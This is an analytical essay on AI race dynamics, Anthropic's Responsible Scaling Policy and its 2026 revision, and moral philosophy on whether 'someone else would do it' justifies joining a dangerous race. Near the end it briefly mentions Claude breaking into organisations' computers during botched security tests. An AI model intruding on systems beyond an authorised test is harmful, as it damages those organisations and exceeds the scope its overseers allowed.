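*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

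Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety level slightly gets a slightly better chance of winning, and this improvement is the same however many teams there are. The price is a higher chance of disaster, but a team's shortcut can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With two evenly matched teams, that happens half the time, and with five only a fifth of the time. So each new team makes cutting corners cheaper for everybody. With *n* teams, the gain and the cost balance when every team chooses:

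**safety level = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)**

The level can't go above 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are three, so the third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

An extra team doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. The effect depends on what the teams know about one another and on how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, which *μ* measures. The table shows the risk before and after a third team joins two others, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *e* set to 0.5.

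| What each team knows | Ability matters little (*μ* = 1) | Ability matters a lot (*μ* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% → 63% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% → 53% | 12% → 17% |

Adding the third team lowers the risk only when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Able teams then expect to win anyway and take full precautions. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Even then, a fifth team would push the risk back up to 4.0%.

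Frontier labs are probably closest to the bottom row, because anyone can test a rival's released models, although unreleased ones are harder to judge. In that case the most capable team always wins, and it takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. When a group left OpenAI to start Anthropic, it divided one team into two.

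A founder could fairly object that every team in the model has the same values, so the table shows the effect of one more ordinary competitor. But the model also implies that founders who see a rival's victory as a catastrophe in itself, which corresponds to a high *e*, will take fewer precautions. They may be right about the rival, but in a three-team race where ability matters little and each team knows only its own ability, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 63% to 75%.

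### Good intentions and lost time

Tan, whose model showed why fear of a shared catastrophe does not by itself hold developers back, also considers a developer that believes its precautions are better than its rival's. Such a developer has an extra reason to launch first, because doing so prevents a more dangerous launch by someone else. Tan calls the result "benevolent preemption" and the extra reason the "saviour premium", which equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of a safe launch.

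Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose launching costs 10, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and each developer has a 0.80 chance of launching safely. A developer will launch first if the prize is worth at least 12.5. If it believes its own chance is 0.84, a prize of about 7 is enough. With the same belief and a catastrophe loss of 200, a prize of about 2.4 is enough. In this model, the developers who most fear catastrophe and most trust themselves are the most eager to launch.

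That isn't foolish if the belief is correct and the rival is about to launch. But two developers can't each be safer than the other, and if both believe they are, both will hurry. Hurrying can also easily erase a developer's safety advantage. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe launch rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Under his formula, a developer that needed two years to reach a 0.84 chance would be back at 0.80 if it launched three months early.

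Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also set out the best reply, which is that slower progress at the frontier could slow safety research too. On this view, safety researchers need capable models to study, as Anthropic argues, and such models may eventually do some of the research themselves.

The reply is partly right, but researchers also need time with each model before the next one arrives. In announcing its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) said that quick tests could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk, so it supported a long laboratory trial. Although Anthropic had ample access to frontier models, the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

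### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company competing with the other to develop a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and it ended at random so that nobody could plan for the last round.

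The player who got furthest won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could have a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results didn't support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

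Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but that result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent hadn't, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

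If the pattern is real, it is uncomfortable for careful labs. Only Unsafe choices gained extra ground in this game, so the players who fell behind, and who were under the most pressure to abandon caution, were those who had been more careful than their opponents.

The experiment is weak evidence about companies. The players were strangers in a short game, with no regulators, employees or reputations to consider. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every player had a rival, so the researchers couldn't compare racing with working alone, and they warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Han also had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI races, though the paper doesn't look like advocacy, since its results section opens with two predictions that failed.

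### The early assurances about the frontier

If a careful competitor is dangerous because it chases the lead, a safety-focused lab could do less harm by not chasing it. Many people believed that Anthropic had promised this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that many people told him, in various wordings, that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, one of the critics he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him this in 2022 while justifying their work at a company in the race. Carlsmith says some early investors may have believed it too.

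Anthropic's early conduct was consistent with such a promise, since it held back its first chatbot in 2022 and let OpenAI release one first. Later it competed for the lead, and by the spring of 2026 Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, very clearly the frontier. People who complained were told that Anthropic had never promised otherwise.

Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what it promised in public. Its founders wrote in 2023 that they had to make every effort to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but they set no limit that an outsider could check. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic broke a promise but concedes that the evidence is largely private. Many employees told him there had been no such promise.

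Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer. He argues that, whatever the exact words were, Anthropic should have known that people were making major life decisions based on this belief, and he saw no sign that anyone there had tried to correct it. A company that benefits from a misunderstanding about its intentions has some duty to clear it up.

The assurance mattered to the replaceability argument because it gave people a reason to think *k* was small. When that reason failed, employees offered Habryka another. They told him that the Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike any vague promises about the frontier, was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it.

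### The scaling policy and its imitators

Anthropic published the policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

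The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the standard in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to such misuse without it. The work required help from busy teams across the company, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do it. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

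By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and some companies built similar classifiers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. They add that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

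This is the best evidence for a race to the top, but some of it didn't depend on having a lab at the frontier. Karnofsky developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023 together with METR, which doesn't build frontier models. Other companies also had their own reasons to want something to show governments, because Anthropic published its policy shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, when political interest in regulation was near its height.

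An outside group couldn't have supplied a working example. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody does. Showing that the classifiers were affordable required running them on a capable model with paying customers. A lab one step behind the leaders could have done so a little later, although OpenAI and Google might have taken less notice of a competitor they didn't fear. It seems reasonable to credit Anthropic with making the frameworks spread sooner, and perhaps with making them better, though nobody can say how many of the 11 companies would have written one anyway.

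Frameworks can also spread without reducing risk, and *b* measures the reduction in risk. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or pauses under certain conditions. One of his readers objected that the EU's code of practice tells companies to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That is a real requirement, but each company judges its own risks. So *b* is probably above zero, and the laws may make some of the gain last, but the frameworks alone don't show that *b* is large.

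### The 2026 revision

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the new version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

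In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also made a smaller change, amending the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the whole document and dropped the pause commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report, says Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

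Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

In Anthropic's rewritten policy, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. The nearest replacement is a much higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

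Anthropic's revised safety policy added a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the overall danger from the company's models, including internal models that pose significant extra risks. The policy now also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

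Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains some conditional promises to delay, and an appendix sets out three situations. The term "highly capable" refers to models that could dramatically accelerate AI research or other fields that affect the balance of power.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
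| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover the situation Anthropic's founders have always warned about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic promises no delay in that situation, though it added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

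### The reasons for dropping the pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats the passage almost word for word.

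This is the same replaceability argument that was a reason to enter the race in 2021, now used as a reason not to stop.

Anthropic also gave reasons that don't depend on rivals. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. No company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

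Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, relied less on competition to justify it. He had pushed for a change since February 2025 because he thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. Managers expected that within about two years models might reach thresholds that required nearly impossible levels of security. Declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold could mean pausing for years, so everyone had an incentive to find that it hadn't. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and reports that could describe the risk honestly without triggering a drastic penalty.

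He also doubted that Anthropic pausing on its own would do any good under current politics. He thought that Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit, and that some companies close to the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. He compared the situation to a contest in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw.

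His forecast about rivals is plausible, but it is as untested as critics' opposite forecast that a public exit would alarm the world. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 shows only that a lab that hasn't promised to pause can still stop frontier training briefly to fix a problem of its own.

### A mixed verdict, and a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception for careless rivals already made its promise to do so conditional. They value the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before release.

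They still have substantial reservations, and think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a published report admitting high risk would draw as much attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports, in which case the influence that spread the frameworks would weaken them. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has.

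People who had relied on the promise were angrier. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He also produced a written exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the policy's words "we commit to pause", and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

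Hubinger maintains that he only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This defence is weak, because a promise to stop at a line means little if the person making it can move the line on reaching it. He has since said that people should now put less weight on his original case for such policies, which depended on the policies becoming regulation. Karnofsky accepts that the first version gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wishes it hadn't. But he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it.

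Most of the critics don't want Anthropic to honour the old policy for its own sake. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable rule, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly rewriting the rules just before a release. He concludes that outsiders now have "only statements of intent" and must decide how far to trust the people in charge. Bloom sees a pattern in which Anthropic replaced a promise about the frontier with a promise about pausing, then dropped that promise too.

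His pattern matters to the replaceability argument because both assurances had answered the objection that joining the race would add to the danger. Someone who accepted the company's case in 2022 because the company would stay behind the frontier, or in 2024 because it would stop if its safeguards fell short, now needs a different reason to accept it.

### No fixed stopping place

If labs judge their conduct against their rivals', the risk they accept can keep rising. Suppose two labs each resolve never to build anything riskier than what they expect the other to build next. Both start with models that carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each expects the other's next model to carry 2%, so each allows itself 2%. For the model after that, each expects 3% and allows itself 3%. They can reach 20% this way without either breaking its rule. A lab with a fixed limit of 5% would have stopped, though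 stopping might not have done any good.

The break-even condition has the same gap. It depends only on the difference between the rival's risk and the lab's own, so the result is the same for risks of 20% and 16% as for risks of 90% and 86%. That may be the right way for one lab to decide whether to continue, if it takes everybody else's behaviour as given. But if every lab decides this way, each lab's next step will be justified by what the others are doing, and none will ever have a reason to stop.

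Defenders of the revision answer that a promise nobody will keep is worse than no promise. Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when the time came, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and then used the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they think is the best option.

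This is a strong case against the old promise, but a weaker one for replacing it with so few firm promises. Williams and Freund themselves suggest some that Anthropic could keep, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. Neither would set a point at which Anthropic must stop, but Anthropic would find it hard to abandon either without anyone noticing.

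The closest thing to a brake in the new policy is a reporting and approval procedure. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both explicitly approve the report. Either could refuse, but the policy doesn't specify when they should.

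Karnofsky, who rewrote the company's policy, thinks it could be right to pause unilaterally in some future circumstances. In February 2026 he said that he had written down what those might be, but he kept the document private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has already passed a point at which he would have paused.

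## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses the one who does it

In the earlier invented example, a safety-focused lab that joins the race at a replacement rate of 0.8 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.25%. Even if everyone accepts those figures, the lab would still be building something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, and the existence of a worse rival doesn't obviously make that all right.

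"Someone else would do it" can be a justification or an excuse. A person who offers a justification thinks the act was right in the circumstances, while one who offers an excuse admits it was wrong and asks for less blame. Anthropic uses the claim as a justification, since it says it takes full responsibility for its actions. Philosophers have argued about such justifications since the 1970s, mostly using examples of weapons research and shootings.

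### George and Jim

The two best-known examples come from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. In the first, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family with a job that is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist replies that the laboratory will stay open if George refuses, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

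Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a square in a South American town where soldiers have tied up twenty villagers. The captain is about to have them shot as a warning to protesters. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, he offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

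Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, can easily answer that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the answer about George was wrong and the answer about Jim was probably right, but not at all obvious. He objected to the reasoning behind both. If only results count, Jim is as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes, and George's opposition to these weapons is just one more preference to weigh. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. In his view, telling George that he must drop a conviction he has built his life around because a keener chemist exists is "an attack on his integrity".

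Williams never gave a formula for why the two cases differ, but he suggested that it might matter whether the people in danger are present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. In that respect, a frontier lab's situation is more like George's than Jim's, because the people it hopes to save are not specific individuals in immediate danger.

The point about integrity is weaker against a lab's founders than it looks, because they say their deepest commitment is to getting the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI, not to avoiding building it themselves. MacAskill makes a similar reply on behalf of a climate campaigner who takes a job at a petrochemical company to fund work against climate change. If her concern is the climate, her disgust at the job is mistaken, because the job serves her cause. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist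 firm, and hated it, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. The reply is less convincing for recruits who had spent years arguing that nobody should build the technology.

### Glover on making no difference

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Jonathan Glover, 1975) is a classic study of this excuse. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he couldn't appeal to integrity to dismiss a weapons scientist who says someone else would do the job. But he saw the danger of accepting the excuse. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer, and if the excuse is good enough for the scientist, it seems good enough for the killer too.

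Glover began with people who think their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The following week, the bandits have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody notices the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts add up to a harm, each person has done a hundredth of it. A lab that calls itself a small part of a large race has therefore done a small part of a large harm, which may still be a lot.

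This principle doesn't settle George's case, because if George takes his bean off the table, someone else puts one back. For cases like that, Glover looked at side effects:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. The person who takes the job instead would probably not have chosen research for its usefulness.
- A scientist who accepts makes the work more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement, and one who refuses on principle makes it slightly less so.
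- A scientist who refuses can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
- A scientist who accepts and secretly works slowly has to lie all the time, and may find it hard to confine the lying to his job.

He also described spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. Small acts can then have large effects, although nobody can say in advance where a spiral starts.

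Glover admitted that side effects won't always count against taking the job. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it. He added that it would matter a great deal if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell behaved differently from others, but that most people attract no such attention. Williams likewise disregarded the example George might set for others, because George has no public role.

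Anthropic's participation has a very public side effect. When a company warns of catastrophe and builds the technology anyway, talented researchers learn that conscientious people do this work. That was much of Wei Dai's reason for declining to invest. In the break-even condition, such effects count against *b*, the benefit of the lab's influence on its rivals. But under the opening assumption, the outcome is still better after counting all of these effects, so taking part is permissible on Glover's view.

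Glover was impatient with people who refuse anyway. He named their attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let the lie into the world, but not through himself. Other people usually suffer for such refusals. In Bernard Williams's example, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one. If Jim said he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think a good trait had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said he had read an interesting article by Williams and must keep his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would think him too fond of his own virtue.

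The charge of squeamishness is fair against Jim, who can count the nineteen people he could save. It is much harder to make against someone who declines to found a lab. That person gives up a reduction in risk estimated at less than one percentage point, and the estimate depends on a replacement rate nobody can observe.

### No worse than the replacement

MacAskill's defence is for people who think morality depends on more than consequences, and who usually object to harmful work on behalf of its victims. In their standard example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others, because that patient would have a complaint. MacAskill asks who has a complaint when the supposed victims are no worse off than if someone else had done the work, and some people are better off.

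MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, an engineer at a petrochemical company who pollutes no more than her replacement would and gives much of her salary away. He thinks all the people whom climate change will hurt most would tell her to take the job if they understood the situation. He compares her to Jim and says that even Williams thought Jim should shoot, though Williams said only "probably".

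Often, though, a different worker harms different people. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so she hurts some people who would otherwise have escaped. Here MacAskill relies on the distinction between harm that someone intends and harm that someone foresees as a side effect. The trader doesn't want anyone to go hungry, and would happily earn the same money elsewhere. What she may do then depends on the comparison with her replacement:

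- If she does less harm than the replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She may do so even if she gives nothing to charity.
- If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an arms factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. The good then has to be much greater than the harm. Saving 101 civilians wouldn't justify killing 100.

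MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, making mess kits and later ammunition, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires Schindler, and MacAskill gives two reasons for this besides the number of people he saved. Schindler intended none of the harm, and he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than anyone else in his position would have.

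The second reason is awkward for a frontier lab. Schindler produced less ammunition than his replacement would have, and George would do slower research than his replacement, so much of the good they do comes from doing less of the harmful work. A frontier lab tries to do more of the dangerous work than its rivals, and to do it better. To follow Schindler's example, it would have to raise billions, hire the best researchers, buy up the chips and then deliberately release weak models. Anthropic's investors wouldn't accept that for long. Since the lab can't claim to be holding anything back, its defence has to rest entirely on how it builds its models. That may be a good defence, but Schindler's case doesn't support it.

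MacAskill also excludes what he calls "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard and child trafficker. He writes that a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work, that trying would discredit the idea of earning money to give away, and that the moral reasons against these jobs are much stronger to begin with. These reasons are sensible, but a hit man who would be replaced anyway, and who gives his fee to charity, leaves nobody worse off than they would have been and some people better off. If he is still doing wrong, being no worse than his replacement doesn't excuse him.

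In its 2015 retraction, 80,000 Hours argued that even if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for another person to shoot the victim first. Most non-consequentialist moral theories imply the same.

Yet Jim also intentionally kills a man who would have died anyway. He differs from the second gunman in that the captives benefit from his act and are asking him to do it, while the gunman's victim neither benefits nor asked to be shot. If Jim picks his victim at random, each captive's chance of dying falls from 100% to 5%.

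### Which case a frontier lab resembles

| | Are the same people in danger either way? | Have they agreed? | Does the agent intend the harm? | Does the agent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The second gunman | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| George | Not necessarily | No | No | He gets a salary |
| The wheat trader | No | No | No | Yes, but she gives much of it away |
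| A frontier lab | Mostly | No | No | It hopes to |

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the same people whichever lab caused it. If the lab does lower the risk, almost everyone becomes more likely to survive, as the captives do. The lab therefore has a better excuse than the wheat trader.

Some people are worse off if the lab takes part, either because the decisive system arrives sooner or because the lab causes smaller harms. Suppose the system would arrive in ten years with a 20% risk if the lab abstained, and in nine years with a 19.25% risk if it took part. Someone with nine and a half years left to live faces no risk from that system in the first case and a 19.25% risk in the second. Similarly, the organisations whose computers Claude broke into during botched security tests would not otherwise have suffered those particular break-ins. The lab therefore has to fall back on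 the argument about side effects.

Nobody has asked the public, so the lab can claim only the hypothetical consent that MacAskill describes, the consent that well-informed people would give. Jim's captives can see the soldiers, but the public would have to rely largely on people who work at labs to tell them about the danger from rival labs. A person could also prefer Anthropic to a more careless developer without agreeing that anybody should develop the technology at all, just as the captives accept Jim's bargain but not the execution.

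A defender might answer that drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking, but those risks are small, and legislators set speed limits and insurance requirements. Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and he supports efforts to prevent that. No one can ask eight billion people individually, so the nearest thing to consent would be a decision by governments that answer to them. A lab that relies on what the public would say if it understood the situation has a strong reason to press for that decision, and to accept it if the answer is no.

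Even Anthropic's harshest critics don't think it intends a catastrophe, so it isn't like the second gunman. But it does foresee the danger, which it has described to shareholders. If the lab lowers the overall risk, it is like the person who diverts the train, but if it raises the risk, it is like the pilot, who needs benefits far greater than the harm. The founders can't know whether the lenient standard or the strict one applies to them, because that depends on the unknown replacement rate.

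Profit doesn't make things worse for the victims, and a gunman who shoots for nothing is no better than one who takes a fee. But profit does give outsiders a reason to check the estimate that someone else would do it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short piece prompted by Tony Blair's defence of British arms sales in 2002, observes that people mostly use this argument when they would lose something by holding back. The piece wrongly claims that no theory based on consequences could accept the excuse. Such theories compare an act with its alternatives, so they could accept it. It is still reasonable to suspect the motives of people who use the argument, and Jim is easier to trust partly because he has nothing to gain.

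A frontier lab is probably most like someone who diverts a train without being able to see how many people are on each track, and who stands to earn a great deal by doing it.

### Harm that several labs cause together

Comparing each agent with a substitute gives strange results when several agents could each cause the harm alone. Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, recalls an example from his earlier book in which two men shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man makes a difference to whether he dies. If we judge each man separately, neither seems to have done wrong, which is absurd.

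Parfit argued that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Nikhil Venkatesh points out in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* that this reasoning doesn't cover George. A weapons programme can continue without any one chemist, so the smallest group whose refusal would end it doesn't have to include him. Venkatesh also notes a difference in timing, since each of the two gunmen fires whatever the other does, while George's rival starts work only if George refuses.

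It is easier to show that a frontier lab acts wrongly under Parfit's principle. Suppose five labs are racing and any one of them could build the catastrophic system alone. If four stopped, the fifth would still build it, so the smallest group that could prevent the catastrophe is all five, including the most careful. By Parfit's principle, each lab acts wrongly, even though none could prevent the harm by stopping alone.

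Parfit allowed one exception. Suppose X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save somebody else, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thought that Y does nothing wrong, because X alone could have prevented the death. Every careful lab would like to be in Y's position. OpenAI's founders treated Google as X, and Anthropic's founders later treated OpenAI the same way. But Y is innocent because the man has already swallowed the poison, whereas Google and OpenAI could still stop.

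By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In the later paper, an unfinished draft, he wrote that we never need to appeal to what people do together. Each person should do whatever will probably turn out best, given what the others are likely to do. On this view, each of us can act rightly while we together act wrongly. Parfit thought that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each of us is blameless, nobody is to blame. He pictured people standing on the lower of two peaks. Anyone who moves alone goes downhill, but they could all reach the higher peak if they moved together. Anthropic describes a similar situation when it says that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would proceed more cautiously.

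Venkatesh finds it unsatisfactory to leave the matter there, since people could say the same of many of the worst things they do. He gives the example of Chuck Prince, who ran the bank Citigroup before the financial crisis. Citigroup had stayed out of the boom in investments backed by American mortgages, and its profits fell behind its rivals'. From 2005 Prince rapidly expanded its business in these investments. As long as the music was playing, he said, "you got to get up and dance". He may well have been right that refusing would have changed little, because other banks would have taken the customers or another chief executive would have taken his job. But together the banks helped to bring on the crash of 2007 and 2008.

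Venkatesh's solution is to apply moral requirements to groups as well as to individuals. George should take the job, but chemists as a group should end weapons research. On this view, Anthropic could be right to stay in the race while the frontier labs together do something seriously wrong. That isn't much comfort to Anthropic, because a group can change course only if its members act. A lab that accepts this account of its position should put real effort into getting all the labs to change course together, and shouldn't treat the others' failure to do so as fixed.

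### If every developer reasons this way

One objection to the replaceability argument is that competitors may be reasoning the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises it against an imagined company, OpenMind, which might defend its mistreatment of an emulated human brain by pointing to the race with its competitors. The paper calls this rationale "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that all act on it create the competition they fear. If they all disregarded it, the competition would ease and they would no longer have that reason to race.

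Glover gave little weight to the question "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But George would be taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in exactly his position did the same, the world would be about as it is now. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can also be disastrous. If a country disarmed alone because it would be good if all countries disarmed, its enemies might destroy it. Parfit made the same complaint.

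"Someone else would do it" is a good answer for George, whose rival is a keen chemist who likes the work and doesn't need the replaceability argument. An AI lab's rivals include people who used that same argument, as Sam Altman did before he co-founded OpenAI. If none of them had found it persuasive, some of the competitors they all cite might not exist. This objection is therefore strongest against starting a lab. By 2026 the older labs had thousands of employees and large commitments, and most would probably carry on for ordinary commercial reasons even if their founders' original argument failed.

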